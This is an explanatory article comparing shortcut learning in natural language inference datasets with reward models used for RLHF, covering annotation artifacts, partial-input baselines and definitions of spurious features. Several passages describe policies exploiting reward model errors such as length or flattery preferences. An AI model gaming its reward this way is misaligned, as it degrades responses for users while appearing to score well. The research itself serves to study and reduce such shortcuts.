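# Lessons from dataset debiasing in natural language inference for reward modeling

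## What are natural language inference and reward modeling, and why compare them?

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither, in which case the premise is neutral towards the hypothesis. Reward modeling is the task of scoring responses to a prompt so that better responses get higher scores. Developers use reward models to train chatbots to fit human preferences, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

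NLI was a standard test of language understanding in the second half of the 2010s. Between 2018 and about 2022, researchers found that models scored well on it partly through shortcuts. A shortcut is a decision rule based on a feature that correlates with the labels in the training data, and it fails where that correlation is absent. These researchers developed many debiasing methods to stop models from relying on shortcuts. Like NLI models, reward models learn from human judgments about pairs of texts and pick up shortcuts, including ones based on length, formatting and flattery.

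### How crowdworkers wrote SNLI and MNLI

The premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors." It is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick," which might or might not be true. It contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch," since the dogs cannot run and sit at once. These examples come from the instructions given to the people who wrote the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015).

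Those people worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. A worker saw the caption of a photo, without the photo, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 pairs. Each premise got one hypothesis per label, so the three labels are almost equally common.

The worker therefore knew the label before writing the hypothesis. Bowman and colleagues had four other workers relabel about a tenth of the pairs, and the final label was the one that at least three of the five people had chosen. Such a majority existed for 98% of the relabeled pairs. The rest of the corpus has only the label that the original worker was asked to write for.

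*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) used nearly the same procedure to build the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MNLI). It has 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten genres of American English that include government reports, telephone conversations and fiction. The training data and the "matched" test set cover five of these genres, and the "mismatched" test set covers the other five. Both corpora have stayed in use longer than the models they were built for. *Lost in Inference* (2024), for example, used them to examine large language models.

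People who write many sentences to order can fall into habits. MNLI's 387 annotators each wrote a true, a possible and a false sentence for an average of about 370 premises. The quickest way to write a false sentence is often to negate the premise, and the quickest way to write a true one is to make the premise vaguer. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) called the resulting patterns annotation artifacts, meaning regularities that come from how a dataset was collected and that predict the label without the intended reasoning.

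One SNLI premise describes a woman who is selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The worker who wrote the hypotheses contradicted the premise by saying that she is not taking money for her sticks, made the neutral hypothesis by adding a motive (she is helping to provide for her family), and made the entailed one by calling the woman and the men "at least three people." Across the corpus, words such as "nobody" and "never" point to contradiction, purpose clauses to neutrality, and generic nouns to entailment. Some of these patterns may come from the instructions given to workers, whose own example contains "animals," "outdoors" and a purpose clause. "Cat" also points to contradiction, probably because so many of the photos described in the premises show dogs. Because of these patterns, a model that reads only the hypothesis can guess the label well above chance.

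As Gururangan and colleagues stress, none of this makes any single example wrong, since a negated sentence can contradict its premise. The problem is in the dataset as a whole, where negation occurs with contradiction far more often than the meaning of "not" would justify.

### Two test sets for shortcuts: HANS and MNLI-hard

Other shortcuts involve both sentences. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, described three rules of thumb that a model could follow without understanding either sentence, each leading it to answer "entailment" too often:

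- Lexical overlap: the premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. This fails for "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor."
- Subsequence: the premise entails any unbroken stretch of its words. This fails for "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced."
- Constituent: the premise entails any complete phrase in its grammatical structure. This fails for "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept."

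Training on MNLI encourages a model to adopt these rules. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model can handle them with a separate rule about negation and keep the overlap rule.

HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) tests whether models follow the rules. It has ten sentence templates for each rule, and the rule gives the right answer on only five of them. 1,000 examples were generated from each template. HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear for these sentences. A model that follows the rules always answers "entailment", so it scores 100% on one half of HANS and 0% on the other.

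HANS is a challenge set, meaning a test set on which a named shortcut gives wrong answers. MNLI-hard serves a similar purpose. To build it, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on hypotheses alone, ran it on the MNLI test sets, and kept the pairs it got wrong. The sentences in MNLI-hard are ordinary ones from crowdworkers, so they are more natural than the template sentences in HANS, but which pairs count as hard depends on one classifier's errors.

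### From preference pairs to a reward

Reward models are trained on comparisons. One or more language models respond to a prompt, and a judge picks the better response. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had about 40 contractors judge responses for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Each contractor ranked four to nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking produced 6 to 36 comparisons.

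Some developers ask how strongly the judge prefers one response, though they often reduce the answer to a plain choice before training. Many now use a language model as the judge. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) writes that academic researchers have found these synthetic preferences perform about as well as human ones, while leading laboratories still regard their human data as a competitive advantage. Lambert also notes that the chosen response only has to be better than the alternative, and sometimes both are wrong.

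To turn choices into scores, developers usually adopt the Bradley–Terry model. This is the assumption that the probability of preferring one response is the logistic function of the difference between the two rewards. For a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The difference inside the brackets is the reward margin. Training minimizes the average negative logarithm of this probability over all pairs:

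$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

A margin of 0 gives a probability of one half and a loss of 0.69. A margin of 2 gives a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13, while a margin of −2, where the model ranks the two responses in the wrong order, gives a loss of 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change it, and a reward of 3 has no meaning by itself. The loss also never compares responses to different prompts.

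This formula doesn't include the judges' reasons for their choice, so any feature that separates chosen from rejected responses can lower the loss, whether or not the judges cared about it. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dataset in which the winning response is the longer one in 80% of pairs. A reward model can reach 80% accuracy on it by counting tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text, without reading the prompt. An NLI classifier that answers "contradiction" whenever the input contains a negation uses the same kind of shortcut.

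Recent evidence suggests that reward models learn accidental features of how their data was collected. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained reward models on many random subsets of two datasets and compared their behavior on a pair when it was in their training data and when it was not. In one dataset, PRISM, the responses came from 21 language models, and which model wrote a response was the strongest predictor of the reward model's behavior. In the other, Community, reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. These users did not differ from the rest in command of English or choice of topics, but nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which is a clear collection artifact. The reward models had only one billion parameters, but a scaled-down rerun with a larger model led to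 the same conclusions.

### What developers do with a reward model

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n selection, which doesn't change the language model. The language model generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user gets the one with the highest score. If four responses score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user gets the first.

Reinforcement learning changes the language model, which in this setting goes by the name of policy. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Stiennon and colleagues used this total reward, where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model:

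$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\, d(x,y), \qquad d(x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

If the policy is ten times as likely as the starting model to give a response, that response loses 2.3β points. The average of $d$ over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Stiennon and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy from settling on a single kind of answer and keeps its responses close to those the reward model saw in training.

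*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) expresses the same idea as a constraint, maximizing the reward without exceeding a fixed KL divergence. KL also allows best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning to be compared on the same scale, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) tracked both by their KL distance from the initial policy. In both procedures, the reward model stands in for human preferences that nobody can observe directly, and enough optimization against it can make the responses worse.

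### Two kinds of accuracy

In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on held-out data collected in the same way as the training data. For NLI, the usual example is accuracy on the MNLI test sets. *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) counts even the mismatched set as in-distribution. The genres in that set are new, but its hypotheses come from the same writing task and show similar habits. Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on data collected differently, often built so that a particular shortcut fails, as in HANS. The two can differ widely. The four models that McCoy and colleagues trained on MNLI all did well on its test set, but they mostly scored below 10% on the HANS examples where the rules of thumb give the wrong answer, where guessing would score 50%.

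For reward models, Ouyang and colleagues measured both kinds in a mild form. They split their labelers into five groups, trained on the judgments of four and tested on those of the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for labelers whose judgments were in the training data and 69.6% for the held-out group. Only the labelers differed, and the prompts and responses came from the same sources, so the small drop is weak evidence about shortcuts. A closer counterpart to HANS would be a set of pairs in which the shorter response is always better, and the token-counting reward model with 80% accuracy would score zero on it.

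Preference labels are also noisy. The labelers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so a reward model with 72.4% accuracy can be about as good as the data allow. In SNLI and MNLI, an individual worker's label matched the majority label in about 89% of cases. The two agreement figures measure different things, but wrong answers are usually easier to recognize in NLI than in preference data.

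### The two tasks side by side

| | Natural language inference | Reward modeling |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A premise and a hypothesis | A prompt and a response; training compares two responses |
| Label | Entailment, neutral or contradiction | Which response the judge preferred |
| Who writes the text | Premises come from existing sources; crowdworkers write the hypotheses | Users or labelers write the prompts; language models write most responses |
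| Who labels it | The writer of the hypothesis; other workers check a sample | Paid labelers, users or another language model |
| Likely shortcuts | Negation, generic words, word overlap | Length, formatting, flattery, the style of a particular model |
| How people use the trained model | Mostly to measure language understanding on fixed test sets | To select responses or to train a policy |

Natural language inference (NLI) and reward modeling are worth comparing because both train models on human labels for pairs of texts, and in both a model can predict many of the labels from a simple feature without making the difficult judgment. Two main differences weaken the comparison. First, a longer response may really be better because it covers more, whereas negation in a hypothesis is no evidence of contradiction without the premise. Second, an NLI model's errors don't change its test set, but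 a policy trained against a reward model produces new responses that reflect the reward model's errors.

NLI researchers spent several years finding out which debiasing methods work, how much they reduce ordinary accuracy, and whether the gains extend beyond the shortcut they targeted. We compare the two fields to see which of those findings also hold for reward models.

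## How much of each task can be solved without reading the whole input?

A partial-input baseline is a model trained and tested on only one part of every input, such as the hypothesis without the premise or the response without the prompt. Researchers compare its accuracy with the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always giving the most common label. A large gain over the majority baseline means that the part the model sees contains clues to the label. In a task that is supposed to depend on both parts, those clues are often annotation artifacts.

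### Hypotheses without premises

Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses single words and pairs of adjacent words, on SNLI and MNLI with the premises removed. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI's test hypotheses correctly, against a majority baseline of 34.3%. On MNLI it reached 53.9% on the matched test set and 52.3% on the mismatched one, against a majority baseline of about 35% on both.

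In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on only the hypotheses of ten datasets. The accuracies below are for test sets, except those for MNLI, which are for the matched development set.

| Dataset | Origin of the hypotheses | Hypothesis-only accuracy (%) | Majority baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowdworkers wrote them for a given label | 69.0 | 34.3 |
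| MNLI | Crowdworkers wrote them for a given label | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| SPR | Templates filled from another dataset | 86.6 | 65.4 |
| SciTail | Science questions and answers turned into statements | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| JOCI | Automatic generation | 62.6 | 57.3 |
| FN+ | Premises with one word replaced | 61.1 | 57.5 |
| DPR | Premises with a pronoun replaced | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| ADD-1 | Premises with an adjective added or removed | 85.3 | 85.3 |
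| SICK | Sentences rewritten by rules | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| MPE | Simplified photo captions | 42.4 | 42.4 |

Relative to the majority baseline, the gains are largest on SNLI and MNLI, the only two datasets in which people wrote a hypothesis to fit a label. On SPR, the hypothesis-only model beat the best published result of 80.6%. On the last four datasets, it gave the majority label every time. Those four are also the smallest, with 3,400 to 10,000 pairs each, so the model may have missed clues because it had too little data.

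Some single words in the hypothesis nearly determine the label. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025) reports word counts from a third of SNLI's training data. Of the hypotheses containing "Nobody," 93% are contradictions. The share is 84% for "sleeping," which rules out almost any activity in a photo, and 88% for "naked," which rules out any description of clothing. Hypotheses containing "vacation" are neutral 94% of the time, and those containing "least" (as in "at least three people") are entailments 92% of the time.

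But these words are rare. "Nobody" occurs 592 times in more than 130,000 pairs. Gururangan and colleagues infer that crowdworkers had many different habits, so a classifier has to combine many clues to reach 67% accuracy. One clue is length. In SNLI, half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments, perhaps because workers often made a true sentence by deleting words from the premise.

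Models that read both sentences did much better on pairs where the hypothesis alone was enough to predict the label. DIIN, one of the best NLI models of the time, scored 93.4% on the SNLI pairs that fastText had labeled correctly and 72.7% on the rest. On matched MNLI, the figures were 87.6% and 64.1%. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap suggests this but doesn't prove it, because a pair with an obvious clue may also be an easy inference. For example, "There are animals outdoors" follows from a sentence about dogs in a field, whether or not the word "outdoors" gives away the label.

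### Questions without passages, and passages without questions

*How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (Kaushik and Lipton, 2018) tested five reading comprehension datasets, in which a model answers questions about passages. Kaushik and Lipton hid the questions by assigning them to passages at random. They hid the passages by replacing the text with random words and scattering the candidate answers among them.

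The Children's Book Test gives 20 sentences from a story and asks which of ten candidates is the word missing from the 21st. When the missing word was a verb, a model scored 55.7% with only the 21st sentence and 52.5% with the story as well. For prepositions, it scored 56.9% without the story and 55.2% with it. The story helped more with names, where a stronger model scored 50.6% without it and 74.9% with it.

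In Who-did-What, the task is to name a person missing from a news sentence, using another article about the same events. A model scored 67.0% with the full input and 52.2% without the sentence. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that it had memorized facts about particular people. In the CNN dataset, where neutral markers replace the names, accuracy fell further, from 77.8% to 38.3% with the passage alone and 25.6% with the question alone.

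SQuAD, in which the answer is a stretch of text from the passage, was the hardest to solve with part of the input missing. The F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 79.1% to 14.8% without the question and to 4.0% without the passage. Kaushik and Lipton call SQuAD unusually well designed. But a model can need both the question and the passage and still use a shortcut. A year before Kaushik and Lipton's paper, as Gururangan and colleagues mention, Jia and Liang had sharply lowered the scores of the best SQuAD models by adding simple misleading sentences to the passages.

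### Why a low score does not clear a dataset

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built an extreme case. They added one code word to each SNLI premise (A, C or E) and one to each hypothesis (B, D or F), so that the combination gives away the label:

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
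| C in premise | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E in premise | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each code word occurs once with each label, so hypothesis-only and premise-only models can't use the code to predict the label. A model that sees both sentences can reach 100% accuracy without understanding either.

Real SNLI data contain milder versions of this. Feng and colleagues trained BERT, a pretrained language model, on hypotheses alone and got 70.1% accuracy. Adding the last noun of the premise raised accuracy to 74.6%, so the extra word let the model solve 15% of the pairs the hypothesis-only model had missed. In one of these pairs, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the noun was "camera." People near cameras tend to smile in the training data, so a crying child near a camera usually indicates a contradiction.

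Preference data could also contain shortcuts that a response-only baseline would miss. For example, flattery often consists of agreeing with an opinion that the user states in the prompt, and a model that saw only the response could not tell whether the response agreed with the user.

### Artifacts in text written by language models

Language models write most of the responses in preference data, so it matters whether they leave artifacts as people do. Proebsting and Poliak tested this in an experiment first published as *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024). They gave three language models the instructions SNLI's crowdworkers had received and a third of the training premises, then trained BERT on the resulting hypotheses alone. Its accuracy was 86% for Mistral 7B, 91% for Llama 2 70B and 96% for GPT-4, compared with 72% for the human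 hypotheses.

The models were more repetitive than the crowdworkers. "Swimming in a pool" appears in over 10,000 of GPT-4's roughly 44,500 contradictions. Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels in a sample of 300, slightly more than for SNLI, so bad labels don't explain the result. GPT-4's writing habits also resembled human ones, since a classifier trained on SNLI's hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, compared with 72% on SNLI's.

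These models date from 2023, but newer ones produce similar clues unless their instructions rule them out. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, had GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Maverick write hypotheses for sentences that appeared on Wikipedia after September 1, 2026. They used two sets of instructions, one following MNLI's and one ruling out the best-known clues, such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers checked the labels. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on MNLI scored 65.5% on the MNLI-style items and 41.9% on the others, compared with 54.3% on MNLI itself. Instructions can evidently remove known clues, but the classifier had learned only MNLI's clues, so it could have missed any new ones the two models introduced.

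### Do current models still use these clues?

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis wrote these items for a larger experiment, published in November 2026. They deleted all the nouns, or other classes of words, from NLI examples and measured how much of their performance eight large language models kept. The measure is the share of above-chance performance:

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{pert}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c}$$

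Here $s_{\text{clean}}$ is accuracy on the original text, $s_{\text{pert}}$ is accuracy on the altered text, and $c$ is the accuracy of guessing. Removing the nouns from MNLI lowered the accuracy of OLMo 3 32B from 90.8% to 73.3%, after a correction for its tendency to favor one answer. Guessing gives 33.3%, so the model kept 70% of its above-chance accuracy.

All the systems that answer without first reasoning kept 36–72% on MNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI, whose annotators had to write hypotheses that fooled strong models. Examples whose premises appear in OLMo's public training data were no more robust than the rest, which is evidence against the explanation that models kept more on MNLI because they remember it from training.

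Clues in the hypothesis are a better explanation, at least for some models. With nouns removed, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on the MNLI items that the hypothesis-only classifier had labeled correctly than on the others. OLMo 3 7B lost 4.0 points less and Qwen3.8-27B 2.0 points less. The advantage reversed when everything except nouns and verbs was removed, including "not," "never" and other small words that carry many of the clues. The other five models showed no consistent pattern on MNLI, and GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on the items that the classifier had labeled correctly.

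The new items give clearer evidence because none of the models could have seen them. When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on MNLI-style items (50–75%) than on items without the usual clues (37–57%). Within the MNLI-style set, they lost 11 to 28 points less on items that the hypothesis-only classifier got right than on items it got wrong, and the difference was statistically significant for seven models. The two sets are small (168 and 148 items) and differ in other ways, such as hypothesis length.

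The models scored 93–98% on the items without clues when the nouns were left intact. They can therefore make the inference when they have to, but a high score on MNLI doesn't show whether they made it there.

### Reward models with the wrong prompt

The direct counterpart for preference data would be a reward model trained on responses alone, with its accuracy compared with the 50% expected from guessing. There appears to be no published experiment of this kind. The available evidence comes from ordinary reward models whose inputs researchers altered after training. This shows how a particular model behaves, but not how much of a dataset can be solved from the responses alone.

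Reward models may well make little use of the prompt, because the loss compares only responses to the same prompt, and datasets rarely include the same pair of responses with a different prompt.

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether QRM-Llama3-8B needs the prompt to compare two responses, using two of the datasets it was trained on. They computed the reward margin between the responses in each pair with the original prompt, then with prompts drawn at random from the same dataset. The margins stayed centered near their original values. If one pasta recipe scored two points higher than another, it would typically still score about two points higher when the prompt was a question about tax law.

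The model may still use the prompt. Suppose that two responses score 5 and 3 with their own prompt, and 1 and −1 with a random one. Both scores fall because the responses are now off topic, but the margin is still 2. The unchanged margin is a concern because best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning mostly depend on comparisons between responses to the same prompt. The experiment covers only one reward model, on pairs from its own training data, where it could have memorized which response won.

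The results of prompt swapping may also depend on small formatting details. *Poolwise* (2026) computed a "random-prompt mismatch margin" for a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. The margin was 3.16 in the usual format and 0.51 without the chat's end-of-turn marker.

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) describes a test closer to a partial-input baseline, in which reward models scored step-by-step solutions without the question. Removing the question generally changed the rewards less than removing parts of the solution did. This comparison can understate how much the models rely on the question, because a worked solution often restates much of it and a small change in reward can still reverse a close ranking.

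### Splitting a reward into prompt-free and prompt-related parts

Mao and colleagues also proposed a way to measure how much of a margin comes from the responses alone. They treat the reward as the sum of a prompt-free reward, which depends only on the response, and a prompt-related reward, which also depends on the prompt. The margin $\Delta r$ splits in the same way.

Mao and colleagues reject averaging a response's reward over many prompts as a way to get the prompt-free part, because a few extreme rewards can dominate the average. In their example, response A gets a reward of 1,000,000 on 0.1% of prompts and 0 on the rest, while response B gets 0 on that 0.1% and 1 on the rest. A has a far higher average (1,000 against 0.999), but the model scores B higher on 99.9% of prompts.

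They therefore average preference probabilities instead of rewards. The prompt-free margin $\Delta r_{\text{free}}$ of a pair is the number that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P(x \mid y_c, y_r)}\Big[\sigma\big(\Delta r(x, y_c, y_r) - \Delta r_{\text{free}}(y_c, y_r)\big)\Big] = \frac{1}{2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and the average runs over prompts that could have produced the two responses. In words, it is the amount one has to subtract from the margin on every prompt so that the model no longer favors either response on average. If three equally likely prompts give margins of 1, 2 and 3, the prompt-free margin is 2. If they give 2, 2 and 100, it is about 3.1, whereas a plain average would be 34.7. Mao and colleagues derive the equation by requiring that the prompt-related preference contain no information about the prompt-free one. Solving it takes no extra model: the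 left side falls steadily as $\Delta r_{\text{free}}$ rises, so a computer can home in on the answer by repeated halving.

The weak point is the choice of prompts. For most datasets, nobody knows how likely each prompt was to produce a given pair of responses. Mao and colleagues give the original prompt a fixed weight and divide the remaining weight equally among random prompts. The result depends on that fixed weight, and if the original prompt gets all the weight, the entire margin counts as prompt-free. The result is more useful for comparing pairs than for measuring how much a reward model ignores prompts.

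The prompt-free margin detects a known shortcut. Mao and colleagues trained a small reward model on a dataset they built, in which the chosen response was longer in 80% of pairs. During training, the margin rose quickly for those pairs and fell for the others.

Another test used pairs from SHP, a dataset of human-written responses, and added copies with the opposite label. Each copy's prompt also included a request for the longest or shortest possible answer, whichever made the new label correct. A model that read the prompts could have learned both versions. Instead, the reward model gave higher scores to the responses that people had originally rejected. Its average score on RewardBench, a standard set of test pairs, was 46.4%, compared with 52.0% without the added copies. The model had only a billion parameters, and larger ones might do better.

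### Reward models trained on half of each response

Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, left the prompt in place and cut the responses. They trained reward models with two billion parameters on the first part of each response and tested them on RewardBench:

| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
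| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |
| SHP | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 68.8% | 67.1% |

Accuracy was about the same with half of each response as with the whole, and for RLHFlow it was higher. It changed more within some categories than overall. With half of each Skywork response, accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 80.7% to 73.2%, while accuracy on reasoning rose from 70.4% to 77.7%. Results were similar for SHP, whose responses people wrote, so the effect isn't limited to text from language models.

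Qi and colleagues take this as a sign that current methods mainly align the opening of a response. But the opening can be good evidence of quality, since a refusal, a misreading of the question or a wrong approach often shows in the first few sentences. Truncation can also leave shortcuts in place. If the same fraction of each response is kept, the longer one is still longer, so a reward model could still learn to rely on length.

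### When part of the input is legitimately enough

Success on partial input is not always a fault. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also tested yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical dataset that supplies evidence passages with each question. Without the passages, five language models kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance. A simple classifier trained on the questions alone did no better than the majority baseline, so the wording offered no obvious clues. The language models most likely knew the biomedical facts already.

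Responses can likewise be good or bad regardless of the prompt. An incoherent answer is worse than a coherent one to almost any question, and a reward model should keep a score margin between them when the prompt changes. Mao and colleagues call large prompt-free margins "prejudice" and prioritize training pairs where they are small, which treats a penalty for incoherence the same way as a reward for length. If a response-only baseline reached 70% accuracy on a preference dataset, that figure would reflect both accidental patterns in how the models wrote the responses and differences in quality that the judges cared about, and accuracy alone could not separate them.

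## When is a feature that predicts the label a bias rather than a sign of quality?

Separating accidental patterns from real quality requires a definition of when a predictive feature is illegitimate. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) proposed several in 2021 and 2022. In one pair from MNLI, the premise is "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time," and the hypothesis, which contradicts it, is "The differential will not grow." The definitions differ even on whether the word "not" is a legitimate feature here.

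### Should any single word predict the label?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, hold that no single word should. They define a competency problem as a task in which every feature $x_i$, taken alone, leaves all labels equally likely:

$$p(y \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{|Y|} \quad \text{for every label } y \text{ in the label set } Y$$

In NLI, pairs containing "not" should then be contradictions exactly a third of the time. They are contradictions more often, so the correlation counts as spurious, even though "not" is what makes the example above a contradiction. Gardner and colleagues reason that a sentence's meaning depends on how its words combine, so a model that predicts labels better by using one word alone has learned how people wrote the dataset.

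They also model how such correlations arise. Suppose that a task has two labels, 0 and 1, and that a person draws examples from an unbiased source. Whenever an example has both the word $x_i$ and the label 0, the person discards it with probability $r_i$ and draws again. In the resulting dataset,

$$p(y=1 \mid x_i=1) = \frac{1}{2-r_i}$$

Of 100 examples with the word, 50 have each label. If $r_i$ is 0.5, the person discards 25 of the 50 with label 0, and two thirds of the remaining 75 have label 1. Collecting more data the same way only makes the estimate of this fraction more precise. Hiring more annotators helps if their habits differ, but annotators who read the same instructions may share habits.

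More data does make small biases easier to detect. Gardner and colleagues computed a z-statistic for each word in SNLI:

$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of the word's $n$ occurrences that have a given label, and $p_0$ is one third. If the share is 40%, z is 1.4 for a word that occurs 100 times and 14 for one that occurs 10,000 times. A strict correction for testing 28,000 words raises the threshold to about 5. Many ordinary words exceeded it, including "to" and "for," which predict neutral, and "there," which predicts entailment.

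A model trained on SNLI had learned some of these correlations. Given a single word as input, it assigned the word's associated label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability for the 50 most skewed words than for the 50 least skewed. One-word inputs are unnatural, so this is weak evidence about how the model treats the same words in sentences.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing single words is not enough to remove shortcuts, and that balancing everything would leave nothing to learn. In their toy dataset, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, but a model can still memorize the four pairs and then misjudge "not very good." Balancing word pairs too would block this shortcut, but it would also remove the only evidence of what "not" does. They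 leave open whether some level of balancing removes all the shortcuts and keeps enough to learn from.

Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that a perfectly balanced dataset would be desirable anyway. Writers leave most of the context unstated, so readers rely on default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive gifts. A model trained on a perfectly balanced dataset would learn no such defaults. Schwartz and Stanovsky would rather train models on many different uses of negation and let the models decline to answer when the context is unclear. They make an exception for social stereotypes, which models should not use as defaults.

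People who disagree about whether a predictive feature is a bias partly have different purposes in mind. Gardner and colleagues accept that the word "amazing" is useful for sorting movie reviews, and object to relying on it only in a test of language understanding. Developers build reward models for practical use, which is a reason to keep useful correlations. But a policy trained against a reward model can produce responses in which those correlations no longer hold.

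### Does changing the feature change the label?

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, distinguishes two properties that are easy to confuse. A feature is uninformative if the label is statistically independent of it. The label is counterfactually invariant to a feature if changing only that feature never changes the label.

A word can predict the label even if changing the word wouldn't change the label, and vice versa. Suppose reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, so 75% of the sentences about pizza are positive. "Pizza" then predicts the label, but replacing it with "sushi" in "the pizza was delicious" leaves the sentence positive. Suppose instead that reviewers negate exactly half of the sentences that would otherwise be positive and half of those that would otherwise be negative. Neither "isn't" nor "delicious" then predicts the label by itself, but changing either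 one reverses the label.

Eisenstein concludes that researchers should target features, such as "pizza," that predict the label but can be changed without changing it. Finding them requires knowledge of the task, because dataset statistics measure only how well a feature predicts the label. By this standard, "not" is not an artifact in the MNLI example, because removing it changes the label.

Judging a model's response to an edit also requires knowing whether the edit should change the label. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests, which change something that should not matter, from sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that should reverse the label.

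Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, measure the effect of a feature in both directions. Let $Y(\cdot)$ be the label that an example would have after a change. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that replacing the feature would change the label. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding it to an example with another label would produce the label in question:

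$$\text{PN} = P\big(Y(X_i \neq x_i) \neq y \mid X_i = x_i,\ Y = y\big)$$

$$\text{PS} = P\big(Y(X_i = x_i) = y \mid X_i \neq x_i,\ Y \neq y\big)$$

PN and PS are both averages over the contexts in which the feature occurs. Joshi and colleagues call a feature spurious to the extent that its PS is below 1. An irrelevant feature has a low PN and a low PS, while a necessary feature has a high PN and a low PS. The word "not" is a necessary feature because removing it from "The differential will not grow" removes the contradiction with the premise, but adding it to an arbitrary hypothesis often produces no contradiction.

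Most of the known shortcuts in NLI use necessary features. Even the word "cat" often affects the correct label, though its correlation with the label looks like an accident of SNLI's photos. Changing "dog" to "cat" in "A dog is running through a field" makes the sentence contradict a premise about two dogs. To study an irrelevant feature, Joshi and colleagues had to create one by adding "!!" to some MNLI hypotheses, 90% of which were neutral.

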